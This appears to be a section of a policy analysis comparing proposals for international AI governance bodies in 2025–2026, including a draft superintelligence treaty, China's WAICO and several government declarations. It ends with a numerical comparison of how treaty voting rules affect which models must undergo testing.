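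*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), sets out voting rules in much more detail. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its drafters offer it as an illustration, call its numbers guesses and say they are not well versed in international law.

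The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. The agency would change the training threshold as follows:

1. The agency's technical staff, through its director-general, propose the new threshold. If delay would pose a security risk, the director-general can apply it at once for 30 days.
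2. The council tries to reach consensus for up to 24 hours.
3. If it fails, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes can be enough.
4. The change binds every party, and none can opt out.

Six governments could therefore tighten a limit on American and Chinese developers even if both countries voted against it. The draft sets no numerical bounds on how far the threshold can move. Its main text is much harder to change, because any party can block an amendment by rejecting it within 90 days, even if the council recommends it. Each party would thus give very broad general consent to new thresholds but keep a veto over changes to the voting rules.

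A party could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members. Given credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack.

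The last of these powers has the weakest legal basis. A treaty cannot remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter, which generally forbids the use of force. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and most governments reject attacks on threats that are not yet imminent. The draft requires members to promise not to retaliate against one another, but a non-member with nuclear weapons would not have made that promise.

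### China's organisation and its legal status

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Twenty-nine states signed at first, none in the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, Fudan University (2026) reports.

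The agreement has since reached 38 signatories, but it binds only those that also ratify or accept it. China's foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026).

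It is unclear whether the agreement itself was in force by the end of November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru first gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, then as the date the Russian decree took effect, which seems more likely. The organisation has started work regardless. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes its first summit, in Beijing.

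Klerk.ru lists the organisation's tasks as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and helping industries adopt AI. None of these requires the power to outvote members. An article in The Business Times argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. This is plausible if it helps poorer members obtain Chinese technology, but that influence would do little to restrain Chinese developers.

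Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes an organisation that could make and enforce binding standards for civilian AI. His article, *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), appeared on Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing. Under his proposal, states would begin with a framework convention and add protocols as they agreed on more. An advisory council would give developers and affected communities a voice. The announced tasks of the Chinese-led body are much more limited.

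The table compares the four AI proposals. For the Chinese organisation, it relies on the tasks that officials and news reports describe.

| Proposal | Who makes later decisions | What a dissenting member can do | What happens to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | A new organisation sets standards and certifies | Ignore a standard and lose its certificate | Members restrict trade with them |
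| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes oversee audits and can order a pause | Contest the findings, since the pause needs no new agreement | They owe nothing under the treaty |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | A 15-member council, by majority | Comply, or leave after giving up its AI chips | Members withhold chips and may use force |
| WAICO | Members, through consultation | Decline to take part in a project | They miss out on shared projects and technology |

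### What the government texts of 2026 commit anyone to

Governments put forward several texts of their own in the autumn of 2026. The official version of the first, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dates from 21 September. Finland and Norway led the initiative. It contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts.
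- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish page lists 22 leaders and ministers, two of them Finnish, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because she counted Finland twice or because another country had joined. The Call remains open, so the number may have grown. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

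The Call uses the word "mandatory" only for tests in protocols that companies would write, and it asks states only to explore a new institution. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) overstates this by describing the Call as seeking binding government oversight.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards" at the General Assembly on 26 September. He also suggested an institution that would set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does, and verify compliance, as the IAEA does. He then told reporters it was too early to conclude that a convention was necessary, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

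A framework convention usually sets out principles and creates institutions, and leaves the demanding duties to later protocols that each state can decline. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed. Singapore's idea could therefore attract many members without binding any of them to a limit on frontier models.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also supported letting national approaches differ, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must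 be held accountable, as companies in aviation and medicine are, Xinhua reports. A secretary-general cannot impose any of this. The summit's own call to action is mainly a request for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity.

The Paris declaration of 9 November has fewer government signatories than the Call for Control but includes companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society representatives, with a note that the list was still changing. The Dutch text and the French president's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include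 verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not.

Signatory developers promise to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. If kept, this promise will cover a stage that the EU's AI Act largely leaves out. The developers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards, but only those that national authorities establish or recognise. They would therefore have no standards to comply with if their government set none.

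Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration creates no tribunal, inspectors or penalties, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it had no means of enforcement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

None of these initiatives legally binds a state. The WAICO agreement is the only treaty among the documents governments produced in 2026 to build a new AI body.

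### The case against a central body

The American government objects to central control of AI in principle, as it told the Security Council in September. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House had already complained that international bodies promoted "burdensome regulations" and that Chinese companies influenced some of their standards. The administration prefers voluntary measures at home, such as the accord that six large technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. A council like the one in the draft treaty would give the United States one of 15 votes on the future of an industry it leads, and it is hard to imagine the Senate approving that under any recent president.

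Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue in *Global AI governance* (2024) that an ambitious new institution faces two layers of obstacles. States compete over AI and disagree about which of its problems matter most, and the international organisations that might help them cooperate are already gridlocked. They would rather strengthen the existing "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions without a single head, by coordinating those institutions better and giving them more capacity. If one forum is blocked, work can continue in another.

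Some officials doubt that Europe needs more rules. Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

The same CNA report describes an open letter that took the opposite view. In it, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, there would still be a case for common containment standards, since aviation and nuclear regulators also write rules to prevent engineering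 failures.

Supporters of a central body can also point out that overlapping institutions let a government or company choose the weakest one. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the two designs in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body could reduce such forum shopping and coordinate policy better, but might also be slow to create and brittle. It would have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and shallow rules that many do.

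Roberts and his co-authors have the better argument on testing methods and incident reports, where several institutions can make progress without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Their approach is less convincing for a limit on dangerous training, because better coordination among bodies that cannot bind either country would not give any of them that power.

### One threshold change under three voting rules

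Every proposal for a new body starts with a treaty or voluntary membership, so a state can stay out. The founding text then determines how many later rules the body can make without asking its members to consent again.

Suppose 60 states, including the United States and China, have ratified a treaty that requires outside testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers in these states plan to train ten such models next year, and another 20 with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Experts recommend lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Fifty-nine governments agree, but one opposes the change. It is a major AI power whose companies plan to train five of the ten larger models and nine of the 20 smaller ones.

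| Rule in the founding treaty | What happens | Models that must undergo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The threshold stays at 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Opt-out | The opposing state keeps the old threshold | 10 + 11 = 21 |
| Two-thirds vote, and the opposing state complies | The new threshold applies to everyone | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Two-thirds vote, and the opposing state leaves | The new threshold applies to the other 59 | 5 + 11 = 16 |

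If *p* is the chance that the outvoted state stays and complies, the two-thirds rule covers 30*p* + 16(1 − *p*) models on average. This is more than the 21 covered under the opt-out rule only if *p* is above about 36 per cent.

This count treats all models as equally dangerous. If each of the larger models counts for as much as five smaller ones, the totals become 50 under unanimity, 61 under the opt-out rule and, under the two-thirds rule, 70 if the outvoted state complies or 36 if it leaves. The two-thirds rule then does better than the opt-out rule only if *p* is above about 74 per cent. If the state left, the world would also be worse off than if nobody had proposed the change, because the treaty would no longer require any tests for the five largest models there.

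Under the opt-out rule, a second AI power might exempt its own developers after its rival did, even if it had voted for the lower threshold. The table leaves out this weakness. If the second power's companies were building seven of the smaller models, the number tested would fall from 21 to 14.

The draft treaty on superintelligence is meant to raise *p* by making a departing state give up its chips. Certification would raise it through trade. Both make leaving more damaging, but they also give a major AI power more reason not to join. A fixed range for the threshold, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, would make joining less risky. A new treaty could also adopt the draft's 30-day emergency change but have it lapse for any party that did not agree to extend it.
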